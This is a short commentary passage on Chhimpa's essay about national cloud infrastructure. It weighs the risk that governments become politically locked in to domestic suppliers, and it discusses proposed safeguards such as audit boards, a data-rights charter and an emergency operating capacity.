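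Chhimpa's essay gives few measurements of lock-in, and some of its most worrying examples come from authoritarian states, so it doesn't show that national clouds usually weaken democracies. But the concern that they could is plausible. A ministry that has spent £2 billion on a national cloud may press agencies to use it even when another service works better, and legislators may protect a company that employs people in their districts. A home supplier could then be politically harder to leave than a foreign one.

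Chhimpa proposes independent boards with legal powers to audit national clouds, a charter of citizens' data rights passed by the legislature, and a right for the state to take over operations temporarily in an emergency. The state could use that last right only if it employed people who could run the system. A parliament could therefore fund a national cloud on the condition that it trains a public team to operate it and moves at least one real service to another provider every year.
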